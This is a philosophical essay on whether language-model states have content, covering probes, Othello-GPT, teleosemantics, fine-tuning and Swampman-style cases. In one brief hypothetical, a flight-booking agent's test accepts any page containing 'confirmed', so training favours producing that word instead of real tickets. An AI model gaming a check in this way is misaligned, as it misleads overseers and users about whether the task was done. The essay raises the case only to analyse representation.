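Intermediate causes are another difficulty. A dog affects a person's brain only through patterns of light and sound, and it affects a language model only through tokens. If the word "dog" were the only route from dogs to a state in the model, dogs could not activate the state unless the word did, but the word could still activate it even if people stopped using it for dogs. By Fodor's test, the state would then mean the word. With many routes ("hound", "Labrador", "chien"), there may be no basic connection on which all the others depend, in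 which case the theory gives the state no content.

Critics also ask why these dependences should exist. The obvious explanation, that foxes remind us of dogs because the state means *dog*, is circular, since the dependences are supposed to explain content.

In some ways, networks are ideal for testing the theory. Fodor claimed the right to stipulate what would happen if a law failed, but a researcher could edit a network's weights until dog texts no longer activated the state, then check whether wolf texts still did. She could then restore the weights, edit them until wolf texts no longer activated the state, and check dog texts.

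But there are many ways to break a connection. If the state responds to words common to text about dogs and text about wolves, such as "fur" and "paws", removing that response will break both connections. If the researcher removes only the response to "dog", the wolf connection will probably survive. Fodor's theory requires one of these edits to be the right one but doesn't specify which. The experiment would show how the state works, but there might still be no answer about which connection depends on which.

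### Probes and interventions

Most experiments on networks test something more modest. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents some property of a text. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. These criteria are elements that many theories of representation share, and Harding doesn't claim that they are necessary and sufficient conditions.

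To test for information, a researcher trains a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations alone, and then tries it on new inputs. The probe's average loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

where h stands for the activations and the loss is in bits. In the dog example, a probe that gives "dog" a probability of 0.67 when the state is active and 0.01 when it isn't has a loss of about 0.20. Subtracting this from 0.47 gives the 0.27 bits calculated earlier. A worse probe would give a lower bound, so a failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent.

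A successful probe can also mislead. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that it is not obvious what to conclude from good performance. A powerful probe might do processing that the network itself never does. Baker and colleagues point out that signals leaving the retina already contain information about which object is in view, but extracting it takes a lot of further processing. Harding therefore suggests using small or linear probes, which are more plausible stand-ins for the way later layers read the activations.

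Whether the system uses the information is a causal question, so answering it takes an *intervention*. The researcher edits the activations so that probes for the property become less certain, while the predictions of probes for other properties stay the same. If the system uses the information, its output should then get worse in the way that hypothesis predicts. Suppose a model reads "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about grammatical number makes each 50%, the model was probably using it. If the model switches to "was" instead, its performance may be worse, but that isn't evidence that it was using number.

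Editing the information about one property without affecting the rest is difficult because the same activations carry information about many properties. An edit aimed at grammatical number could also disrupt the model's analysis of the sentence. Nobody can train a probe for every property to check for such side effects, so this evidence comes in degrees.

In Millière and Buckner's example, a model classifies a singular subject as plural and gives it a plural verb. Harding tests for this kind of misrepresentation by correcting the activations and checking whether the output improves. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for whether something is a representation doesn't need misrepresentation as a separate criterion. That may be right for a laboratory test, but a theory of content still has to explain what makes it an error to classify the subject as plural.

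These methods don't solve the disjunction problem, because the researcher chooses the property. A probe for "dog or wolf" would do even better than a probe for "dog". Interventions can narrow the options. For example, if switching the state on made "leash" and "kennel" more probable but had no effect on "howl", that would favour *dog*. But what counts as an error depends on the system's task, which Harding stipulates. If no experimenter stipulates the task, something else has to fix it, and many philosophers appeal to selection.

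### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves. The model's vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The training data included neither the rules nor any picture of the board.

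The trained model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memorized games cannot explain this result. Li and colleagues trained another version without the games that begin with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and it still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20%. A slightly more complex probe had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

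Goldstein and Levinstein explain that this isn't enough, because the activations might record only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules of Othello in its own training and computed the board from those moves.

So Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe indicated a different state for one square, then let the model continue. If the model had been using the board state, its predictions should now match the legal moves on the *altered* board. The edits reduced the average number of errors, measured against those moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. On a further 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because no training game could have contained those positions.

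Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect whether a disc was black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were over 99% accurate in the later layers, compared with about 75% for black, white and empty. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer flipped a disc in the model's representation of the board, and this worked as well as the original method.

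This is a real example of the dog and wolf problem. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out a disc's colour from its owner, so the activations carry information about both. Information alone can't determine whether the content is *black* or *mine*. The simpler format and the successful edits both favour *mine*.

The model's representation of the board doesn't explain everything it does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it may rely partly on rules of thumb. But editing its representation of the board still changed its predictions in these late positions. The basic finding has also held up in larger models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5,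 and report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board without supervision.

### Finding features without choosing them first

A probe can only find what someone thought to look for, a limit that newer methods partly avoid. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations down into a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at once, without labelled examples. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers have used them to find thousands of interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, including features for particular people and for errors in computer code. "Activation oracles", from 2026, are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English.

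Circuit tracing follows the steps by which a model's features produce one another and finally an output. Ameisen and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues developed it in two 2025 papers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, it showed the model combining separately stored facts to answer a question, and activating features for a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. Tracing gives much better evidence of a state's causal role than a single edit does, because it connects the state to the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

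The same work found that many of the same features are active for a concept in English, French and Chinese, with separate machinery for each language only near the output. This bears on whether a state is about a thing or a word. A feature that responds equally to "dog", "chien" and "狗" isn't about the English word, but it could still be about words for dogs in any language rather than dogs themselves.

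Researchers still have to interpret what these methods find. They usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so a feature labelled "dog" that sometimes responds to wolves raises the original problem again. An activation oracle has its own training history, and its answers, like those of a powerful probe, could reflect inferences that the model being studied never makes.

### The octopus and the long way round

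Othello is a special case because the list of moves, together with the rules, completely determines the state of the board. Sentences about dogs don't determine what dogs are like, or whether there are any. Many people think language models fail here, because nothing in their training puts them in contact with dogs.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the point in 2020 with a story about two castaways on neighbouring islands who exchange messages by telegraph. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns the statistical patterns in the signals. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. Bender and Koller predicted that she would discover the deception when she asked about something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult.

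Coelho Mollo and Millière think this prediction now looks doubtful, since language models often give plausible answers to such questions. In their version, the castaways may never notice the change. That leaves the claim about meaning, that "coconut" in the octopus's messages is about coconuts only because a human reads it that way.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that there is a causal connection, though a long one. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model's states. They add that representation can't require the thing represented to be a direct cause. A falling barometer represents a coming storm, though neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

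They also suggest that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the signals, as scientists do about things too small to see. This is plausible, but it doesn't help a causal theory explain content, because a hypothesis about coconuts already has content.

The long causal chain answers the claim that text-only systems have no connection to the world, but it doesn't settle which part of the chain their states are about. A writer's beliefs, the words she chose and the tokens that encode them all lie between a dog and an activation, and a state usually carries more information about the links nearer to it. When the predictor processes a short story with a dog in it, its state reliably indicates the words on the page but not whether the author had a dog.

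The assistant's answer about Canberra raises the same difficulty. Canberra is the capital of Australia throughout any sample of present-day texts, so no internal state can make this fact more probable, and the mutual information between the state and the fact is zero. To find a connection, we have to consider counterfactual cases. If Australia had chosen a different capital, people would have written a different name, and the trained model would give a different answer. But the model would also give a different answer if Canberra were still the capital and nearly everyone had written the wrong name. Its state depends more closely on what people wrote than on which city is the capital.

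An agent booking a flight has a shorter causal chain between the world and its internal state. When it checks the airline's website, that state can depend on whether a seat to Canberra is available today, and if the seat is taken, the next check can change the state. A camera would similarly shorten the chain between dogs and a system's internal state, though a wolf in front of the camera might still activate the same state.

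## Functions that come from selection and training

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Pumping is their function and the noise isn't, since animals have hearts today only because past hearts pumped blood. A heart that can no longer pump still has this function, which is why a doctor can call it defective. *Teleosemantics* is a family of theories that explain content through such functions. In the simplest version, a state is about whatever it has the function of carrying information about, and it misrepresents when it fails to perform that function.

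Appealing to a system's history would help settle what the state that responds to both dogs and wolves means. If the system has the state because responding to dogs was useful in the past, then the state means *dog*, and wolves activate it in error, even if they do so often now. The system's history also determines its task, so no experimenter has to stipulate it.

### Where functions come from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes an influential definition from the philosopher Karen Neander. Roughly, a trait's function is what past traits of the same type did that helped an organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for the trait. A trait can have this *selected function* without being able to perform it. For example, a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin,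 even if it can't. Selected functions don't depend on anyone's intentions, so a naturalistic theory can use them.

Natural selection can't be the only source of functions, since humans didn't evolve to have a concept of uranium. David Papineau and Fred Dretske both allow functions that come from learning. Justin Garson argues that things can undergo selection without reproducing, such as brain connections when some persist and others disappear. Functions can also change. Penguins have flippers because their ancestors' forelimbs were good for flying, but flippers no longer have the function of flight, so some theorists count only recent selection.

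On all of these accounts, if an exact duplicate of a thinking person formed by chance, it would have no functions and so no mental content. Many people find this very hard to accept.

### The frog's dinner

When something small, dark and moving passes a frog, its visual system sends a signal to its motor system, and the frog darts out its tongue. In the wild, it often catches a fly this way. Suppose someone flicks a black pellet past the frog, and the frog snaps at it. Has the frog's internal signal misrepresented the pellet?

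In Ruth Millikan's theory, every representation goes from a *producer* to a *consumer*, and selection has shaped the two to work together. To find a signal's content, we first ask what the consumer did in the past that explains why it still exists. Then we ask what the signal had to correspond to, on those occasions, for the consumer to succeed in its usual way. In a frog, the consumer is the mechanism that makes it snap at prey, and frogs still have this mechanism because it got food into them. For it to do that in its usual way, the signal had to correspond to food, so the signal means something like "frog food here now". The signal doesn't have to be reliable. A beaver that slaps its tail on the water to warn other beavers may often raise a false alarm, but the slap still means danger, because diving for cover helped beavers when there was danger.

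Neander instead asks what the frog's visual system, which produces the signal, has the function of responding to. Evolution can't select for a sensitivity that no frog ever had, and no frog's eyes have been sensitive to nutritional value. They respond to size, darkness and movement, so on her theory the signal means "small, dark, moving thing here", and it is correct about the pellet. The signal can still be wrong, as when frogs with certain kinds of brain damage snap at an experimenter's hand or at their own limbs.

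The two theories agree about flies and hands but not about the other cases here (the last is hypothetical):

| What sets off the signal | Millikan | Neander |
|---|---|---|
| A passing fly | Correct | Correct |
| A black pellet flicked past the frog | Error | Correct |
| A large hand, when the frog has brain damage | Error | Error |
| A motionless fly, when the frog has brain damage | Correct | Error |

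Both theories have awkward consequences. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu, some of which acquire a mutation that makes them respond to red. They enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, and this happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley. The mutation spreads only because it saves kimu from snorf. Millikan's theory implies that the kimu's state represents the absence of snorf and not red, even though a kimu would walk into a group of snorf to reach something red. Millikan accepts this result. On Neander's theory the state represents red, which seems better, but her theory covers only perception. It couldn't cover a thought about tomorrow, because future events don't cause present thoughts.

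The disagreement comes from a gap in the idea of a selected function. The frog's detector responded to small dark things, which helped the frog catch them, and so feed itself and reproduce. Each of these helps explain why frogs still have the detector, so we can't determine from its history alone which of them fixes the content. Millikan and Neander each add a rule for choosing. Others have proposed combining the candidates ("small, dark, moving food"), and Daniel Dennett thinks it is harmless for the content of such a simple state to be indeterminate.

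The fly affects the frog's brain only through light, so a theory must also say whether the frog's state is about the fly or the light. Neander's rule selects the fly, because the visual system responds to light *as a means* of responding to the thing that reflects it, and not the other way round. Dretske at one point required that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways of detecting the same thing, so that no fixed list of nearer causes could be what its state is about. For a language model, text takes the place of light. The model can respond to dogs through "hound", "Labrador" and "chien", and training could add more words, so it may meet Dretske's requirement. Whether it meets Neander's depends on what its training favoured.

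### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that language models undergo selection at least as much as other human artefacts do, because developers make so many choices in building them. Those choices may be enough to give a network a function, like a corkscrew's, but any content that depended on what the developers wanted would be borrowed from them. For the network to have content of its own, the training process itself has to do the selecting.

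Gradient descent resembles natural selection in some ways and not others:

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mutation and mating produce organisms that really differ | A calculation shows how the loss would change if each weight were slightly different |
| Retention | Organisms pass on their genes | Weights carry over from each step to the next, except where a step changes them |
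| Population | Many organisms compete | There is usually one network |
| Direction | Mutations occur whether or not they would help | Each step moves the weights in a direction that should lower the loss |

The lack of a population matters less than it might seem. A child who learns to ride a bicycle doesn't compete with slightly different copies of herself, and most of these theorists want learning to count. What a selected function requires is that a state's effects explain why the system has it. Let h be how active a state is on some input, and let w be a weight that affects the output only by affecting h. Then the chain rule from calculus gives:

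∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂h × ∂h/∂w

The term ∂L/∂h is how much the loss would rise or fall if the state were slightly more active. So gradient descent tends to strengthen the state on inputs where more activity would lower the loss, and to weaken it where more activity would raise the loss. The state therefore grows because of its effect on the loss, and in one respect this connection is tighter than in natural selection, where an organism passes on useless genes along with useful ones.

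A better objection is that gradient descent adjusts weights directly. It changes a weight because of what a slight change would do, whereas evolution keeps a trait because of what past examples of it did. A state therefore has no record of success when it first begins to form. But training takes a huge number of steps, and after the early ones the state is already helping with real predictions, so later steps depend partly on what it contributes. Engineers also commonly shrink all the weights a little at each step, so a state that does nothing useful tends to fade.

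Gradient descent seems to qualify as a source of functions on an account like Garson's, which requires only that some things persist and others disappear because of their effects. Neander's definition excludes it because the definition mentions genes, but that also excludes anything a person learns at school. Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection, because the agent actually tries different sequences of actions and training makes the successful ones more likely.

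Whole models also form something like a population, because developers compare them, drop some and build on others. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) distinguishes this process from the training of a single model and bases conclusions about the process on explicit assumptions about how models vary, inherit traits and compete.

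A network doesn't divide neatly into a producer and a consumer, but its earlier layers do produce activations that later layers use. Nicholas Shea's version of teleosemantics doesn't need this division. He requires that a system bring about some result in response to varied inputs and in varied conditions, that selection or learning have stabilised this result, and that the system produce it by using internal states with suitable relations to the environment. A trained network could meet these conditions. It is harder to determine which things in the environment its training selected those states to track.

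### What pretraining favours

Suppose that in 80% of the texts where someone names the capital of Australia, the writer wrongly puts "Sydney", and in the other 20% the writer puts "Canberra". If the predictor gives "Sydney" a probability of q and "Canberra" the rest, its average loss on that word is:

L(q) = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

These are natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

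| Predictor | Probability of "Sydney" | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the texts | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Nearly certain of the truth | 0.01 | 3.69 |

A predictor that is nearly certain of the truth has a low loss on one text in five and a very high loss on the others, so its average loss is high. If q is the probability it gives to "Sydney", the slope of the average loss is −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), which is zero only when q is 0.8. Gradient descent therefore raises q whenever it is below 0.8 and lowers it whenever it is above, regardless of which city is actually the capital.

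The predictor can still keep track of the truth. Suppose the 20% of texts that say "Canberra" are all government web pages, and the predictor can recognise one from its opening lines. It can then bring its loss close to zero by predicting "Canberra" on government pages and "Sydney" elsewhere. Pretraining would favour a state that leads to "Canberra" on government pages. We could say that this state represents the capital of Australia or, equally, that it represents what government pages call the capital. Government pages in the training texts always name the actual capital, so the loss gives no reason to prefer either description.

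Dalla Riva gives an exact account of which distinctions a predictor has reason to keep. Let W be the state of the world, C the text so far and Y the next token. The predictor has a code X for the state of the world, which may give several different states the same code. The lowest average loss it can achieve is:

H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the predictor knew the exact state of the world. The second is the added prediction error from giving different states the same code. It is zero only if those states lead people to write the same things in the contexts that occur in training.

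For example, suppose it rains on half of all days. After a certain phrase, diarists write "umbrella" 90% of the time on rainy days and 10% of the time on dry ones. A predictor whose code ignores the weather can do no better than give "umbrella" a probability of 50% every time, for an average loss of 0.693 nats. One whose code distinguishes rain from dry weather can reduce the loss to 0.325. Ignoring the weather therefore raises the loss by 0.368 nats, so prediction favours keeping track of it. If the diarists wrote the same thing whatever the weather, ignoring it would not raise the loss.

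By this standard, tracking the truth can be useful for prediction even when a falsehood is popular. If Sydney were Australia's capital, presumably almost nobody would name Canberra, so the texts would differ from those in the actual world. Distinguishing the two possible worlds would therefore be useful, even though in this one the predictor should usually predict "Sydney".

The theorem is limited as evidence about content. It describes the best possible predictor, and Dalla Riva says explicitly that it doesn't show that real training will reach that point. It also takes the code as given, whereas a text-only model has to work out the state of the world from the text. His experiments with small transformers treated languages as the "states of the world", using translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*. That was a sensible way to test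 the mathematics, but a text's language, unlike the weather, is not something beyond the text. His definition of a state of the world also covers cultural and informational facts as well as physical ones, so it includes "what people say about the capital".

He also predicts two kinds of failure. Pressure towards simpler codes will tend to remove distinctions that reduce loss only slightly. A model that is perfect for its training texts can still fail to distinguish states of the world that its users later need it to tell apart.

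### What fine-tuning favours

Now suppose engineers turn the predictor into an assistant. Someone asks it for the capital of Australia, and a rater gives it a reward of 1 for the answer she thinks is right and 0 for the other. The table shows the average reward for three possible assistants:

| Assistant | All raters know the capital | 80% of raters think it is Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Says "Sydney" 80% of the time | 0.20 | 0.68 |
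| Says "Canberra" 99% of the time | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Always says "Sydney" | 0.00 | 0.80 |

With well-informed raters, training now strongly favours the answer that pretraining penalised. With misinformed raters, it favours an assistant that is even worse than the predictor, since the predictor at least produced "Canberra" one time in five. (Fine-tuning usually also discourages the model from straying too far from its earlier behavior, which would soften this effect.)

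Teleosemantics requires that the truth of the assistant's answers help explain why training kept the states behind them. It doesn't require a guarantee that the model stays connected to the world. As *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues, there is no such guarantee, because people can distort the facts in the texts they write and the ratings they give. But on Millikan's theory, the frog's signal means food even though some of the things the frog snaps at aren't food.

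### The vector grounding argument

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that it is. Their argument that some states of a text-only model refer to things in the world has three premises:

1. A state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.
2. Some internal states of language models carry information about the world.
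3. Fine-tuning for factual accuracy gives some of those states the function of carrying that information.

It would follow that some states of fine-tuned models refer to things in the world.

The argument needs the two conditions in its first premise to be *sufficient* for reference. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière say that reference requires these conditions, but also that a system achieves reference when it satisfies them. They take the conditions from the main teleosemantic theories and add that the system must use the information appropriately. Anyone who rejects teleosemantics can reject this premise. Someone who accepts teleosemantics might still want a rule, like Neander's or Millikan's, for deciding which of several things the state refers to. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that worries about exactly determinate content are misguided, because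 theories of content are scientific theories that should be judged by what they explain.

The second premise relies on the indirect causal chain from things to writers to text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know about it only from what others say, but their thoughts are still about it. Grindrod, who is sceptical of the argument as a whole, agrees that depending on other people's words is no special problem for language models.

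He objects to the third premise. Fine-tuning is a small addition to pretraining, which produces most of a model's abilities, so he finds it odd that fine-tuning should determine whether a model has content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system has content doesn't depend on how impressive it is. Some very simple organisms have states with content, and a system could produce impressive outputs without any. This seems right. As with the penguin's flippers, pretraining may build a state for one purpose, and fine-tuning may then keep it for another.

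They restrict their argument to areas where accuracy mattered during fine-tuning, so it supports less than the general claim that fine-tuned models refer to things. If raters checked hundreds of answers about geography and none about medieval music, it isn't obvious that the model's states about lutes gained any function. Perhaps fine-tuning strengthened a general mechanism for giving accurate answers, which draws on everything the model learned earlier. That would extend the argument well beyond the topics raters checked, but someone would have to show that such a mechanism exists.

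Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pretraining. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a network with limited capacity can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising the descriptions. Their best example is Othello-GPT, which tracks the squares of the board because this helps it predict legal moves. They limit the claim to areas like Othello, where strict rules connect the text to what it describes.

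The example may show less than it appears to, because nobody had played the network's random training games on a real board. The position the network tracks is certainly more than a pattern among neighbouring tokens, but it isn't much like a physical object such as a dog.

They also suggest that a model might acquire functions *during* a conversation. If a prompt gives a few colour words with their numerical codes and then asks for the code of another colour, the right answer depends on what the colour is like. Some research suggests that models solve such tasks by something like gradient descent on their activations, without changing their weights. It is doubtful whether this counts as selection, since the relevant states may last only a moment. Dalla Riva also argues that learning from a prompt doesn't let a model with fixed weights distinguish more states of the world.

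### Co-occurrence, opinion or fact

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), accepts the teleosemantic framework for the sake of argument but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that the internal states of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics (facts about which words appear together), and that fine-tuning redirects these states towards human beliefs, as people express them in texts and ratings. On this view, neither pretraining nor fine-tuning makes the states represent the world that those beliefs are about.

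Dragons help show why someone might think this about pretraining. A predictor needs states for predicting text about dragons just as it does for text about dogs, and gradient descent builds both according to how much they lower the loss. Dragons don't exist, so they can't help explain why the dragon state was useful. If what people write fully explains its usefulness, someone might conclude that the same is true of the dog state. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that dogs explain much of what people write about dogs, while only other writing and pictures explain what people write about dragons. That is true, but it brings back the question of which link in the chain fixes the content. This time they can't set it aside, because their disagreement with the ICML paper is about that question.

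Even if fine-tuned states represent what people believe, they still represent something outside language, as the vector grounding problem requires, because beliefs aren't words. The two sides then disagree about which part of the world the states represent, and so about when they are in error. Suppose that most raters thought the capital of Australia was Sydney and trained the assistant to say so. The resulting state would be wrong if it represents the capital but accurate if it represents what people think.

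The same reasoning may prove too much. Teachers reward the answers they believe, but nobody concludes that what a pupil learns is only about her teachers' opinions. One reply is that she has other ways of correcting herself. She can read a map or travel to Canberra, and a false belief will serve her badly whatever her teacher thought. This is similar to Dretske's suggestion about having many routes to the same thing. An assistant whose raters all rely on memory has no comparable way to be corrected. If the raters look up each answer, or engineers check it against official records, the identity of the capital does more to explain which answers earn a reward. How much of an assistant's training is checked this way varies by subject, so its states may be about facts in one area and about opinions in another.

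The ICML paper also argues that a system can understand the world without having states directed at it. So even if the paper's account of content is correct, models might still understand something about dogs or cities.

The flight-booking agent's reward depends less on anyone's opinion, because the agent has to get a valid ticket. If one of its states tracks whether a seat is available, training favoured that state because acting on it got tickets when seats were available. This is very close to the case of the frog, whose signal was useful because acting on it got food. But the comparison depends on how well the test checks for a valid ticket. If the test accepts any page containing the word "confirmed", training will favour whatever produces that word, and the state's function may concern web pages more than seats.

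Connecting a language model to a robot isn't enough to give the model's internal states new functions. In SayCan, a system that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, a language model broke instructions down into steps for a robot to carry out. The model's weights didn't change when the robot succeeded or failed, so its states gained no functions from the robot's movements. Other robots, such as those that run Google's RT-2, use networks that were trained further to turn images and instructions into successful movements. This training can favour an internal state because it helped a robot's arm reach a cup, for example.

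## Whether the history is required

If functions come only from selection, something with no past has no functions, however well it works. Philosophers usually test this consequence with a thought experiment from Donald Davidson's 1986 address, which Language Log's *Retraction Watch* quotes at length.

### Swampman

In Davidson's thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp where he is standing near a dead tree. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise the friends, since he has never met them, and that he means nothing by the word "house", since he never learned it.

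Ruth Millikan had described a similar case in 1984. Davidson was bothered that the replica had learned nothing, while Millikan was more concerned that it had no evolutionary history. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (2014) argues that both matter. In her view, a person's own dealings with the world determine what her thoughts refer to, and the history of her species determines how those dealings do so.

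It should be uncontroversial that Swampman can't remember Davidson's past, because he wasn't there, and that he isn't married to Davidson's wife. It is harder to say whether *any* of his states are true or false. If he sees a bus coming and steps back onto the pavement, most people would say he believes that a bus is coming. Theories on which all content needs a history imply that he doesn't.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further difficulty. Many philosophers think that conscious experience depends only on the present state of the body. If they are right, Swampman can have a sensation of red. Presumably it then seems to him that he is seeing something red, and that looks like a state with content. Dretske avoided the problem by denying that Swampman is conscious.

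### Accepting the result

Dretske also tried to weaken the intuition. He imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a replica of his old Toyota Tercel, with a "fuel gauge" that doesn't move when the amount of fuel changes. Nothing designed the gauge to measure fuel, so it isn't broken, though our first reaction is to say it is. If we should give up that reaction, perhaps we should give up our first reaction to Swampman too. But someone could easily accept this about gauges and not about minds.

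In a more ambitious reply, Millikan, Neander and Papineau argue that we should choose a theory of content by how well it explains people and animals that actually exist, then accept whatever it implies about Swampman. They compare Swampman to XYZ, which on the usual view seems to be water but isn't. Similarly, if content in fact depends on selected functions, Swampman would seem to have thoughts but wouldn't have any.

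Millikan adds a reason to think that the nature of thought is historical. She is interested in kinds whose members are alike for a good reason, so that studying a few teaches us about the rest. Samples of gold are alike because they have the same inner constitution. Frogs don't all have the same genes, but they are alike because they copy their genes from other frogs and selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Davidson belongs to the human kind through descent, and to a tiny kind containing only himself and Swampman through exact physical likeness. We can infer from facts about humans that Davidson has a salivation reflex, and from facts about Davidson that Swampman has one. But Millikan argues that no empirical connection runs from humans in general to Swampman, so human psychology doesn't cover him. She also thinks that nothing makes one use of Swampman's brain correct and another incorrect,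 so thinking is no more its function than being made into soup.

This argument may exclude trained networks as well as Swampman. If belief is a kind held together by human descent, a network has no beliefs, whatever its training. A defender of machine belief could answer that language models resemble people by no accident, because training fitted them to what people wrote. This explains why the models' text resembles human text, but whether the states that produce the text are also alike is a separate empirical question.

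The comparison with water is also limited, because it justifies departing from intuitions only when the cases are imaginary. Engineers really do copy, merge and edit networks, so a theory that requires a history needs to give a sensible account of the networks that result.

### Copies, imitations, merges and edits

A weight file copied to a new machine keeps its functions. Neander and Alexander Rosenberg suggest finding a trait's function by tracing its line of inheritance and looking for the stretch in which selection favoured some effect. Copying a file is a very direct form of inheritance. Nobody trained the copy, but its weights have their values because training favoured those values in the original. If a disk error damages one copy, a state in it can keep its function but perform it badly, as a damaged pineal gland does.

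For theorists who count only recent selection, a model's traits could lose their functions if a company runs the same file for years without training it, because selection then has no variation to act on. The philosopher Peter Schwartz suggests that a trait keeps its function during such a period if it remains useful, which would cover most models that people still run.

Imitation is harder to classify. In *distillation*, engineers train a new network, the student, to give the same probabilities as an existing network, the teacher. The student may be much smaller and needn't inherit any of the teacher's weights. Its loss on each word is typically

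L = − Σ p(t) log q(t)

where p(t) is the probability that the teacher gives to token t, and q(t) is the student's. This is lowest when the two match. If the teacher gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.8, so should the student, whatever the capital of Australia is.

The student's states therefore have functions from its own training, but that training favoured agreement with the teacher. A history theorist could say that the states represent what the teacher would answer. She could also say that they represent cities, because which city is the capital helps explain which of the teacher's answers were rewarded, and those answers shaped the student. The same dispute arose earlier about raters' opinions, but distillation adds a causal step. It also makes the first reading more tempting, because nothing in distillation corrects the student when the teacher is wrong. However, Millikan allows selection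 to act on memes, which are ideas or practices that spread by imitation, so perhaps the student could inherit a function along with the teacher's answers.

Engineers can also merge two models, most simply by averaging each pair of corresponding weights:

w = (w₁ + w₂) / 2

No step of training favoured that average, but selection never acted on a newborn child's exact combination of genes either, and her heart still has the function of pumping blood. If a state does the same job in both original models and in the merged one, a history theorist can say that the merged model's state inherited that job. The comparison with sexual reproduction is imperfect because, as Millikan points out, genes in a population have to be compatible, so that most random pairings produce a viable animal. Two models have no such history of mixing. If the merged model has a state that neither original had, that state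 has no selected function yet. It might gain one, at least on Garson's account, if engineers test many merged models and keep one because that state helps.

Suppose a researcher edits the assistant's weights by hand so that it names Perth as the capital of Australia. If the state behind the answer had the function of tracking the capital, it still has that function, and the edit has made it misrepresent. If she instead builds a new detector into the network, nothing has selected the detector, so on Neander's theory it has no function of responding to anything, except perhaps one derived from the researcher. A theory based only on the consumer could assign content to the detector's signal, provided that later layers already had a history of using signals in that format. Millikan's own theory is stricter, because it requires selection to have shaped the producer and consumer to work together.

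Millikan's theory can, however, assign content to many new states. An octopus has a mechanism whose function is to camouflage it. When the mechanism produces a pattern to match a particular stretch of seabed, that pattern has a *derived* function, even if no octopus has produced it before. Similarly, a network could form a new state in response to a prompt, and the state could derive its function from the trained mechanism that formed it. No such mechanism formed the researcher's detector.

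### Weights drawn at random

A file filled with random bits could happen to match the assistant's weights exactly. For a model with seven billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this is one in a number about 34 billion digits long. A model run from this file would give the same answers as the assistant, and every probe and intervention would have the same result on both. History theories imply that a copy of the assistant has content and the random file has none.

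Fodor thought that scientists shouldn't classify things by their history. Scientists want causal explanations, so they should group things by what those things can cause, and the two files can cause exactly the same things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that biology would look very different on this principle, since Swampman's kidneys would count as kidneys but those of many people on dialysis wouldn't.

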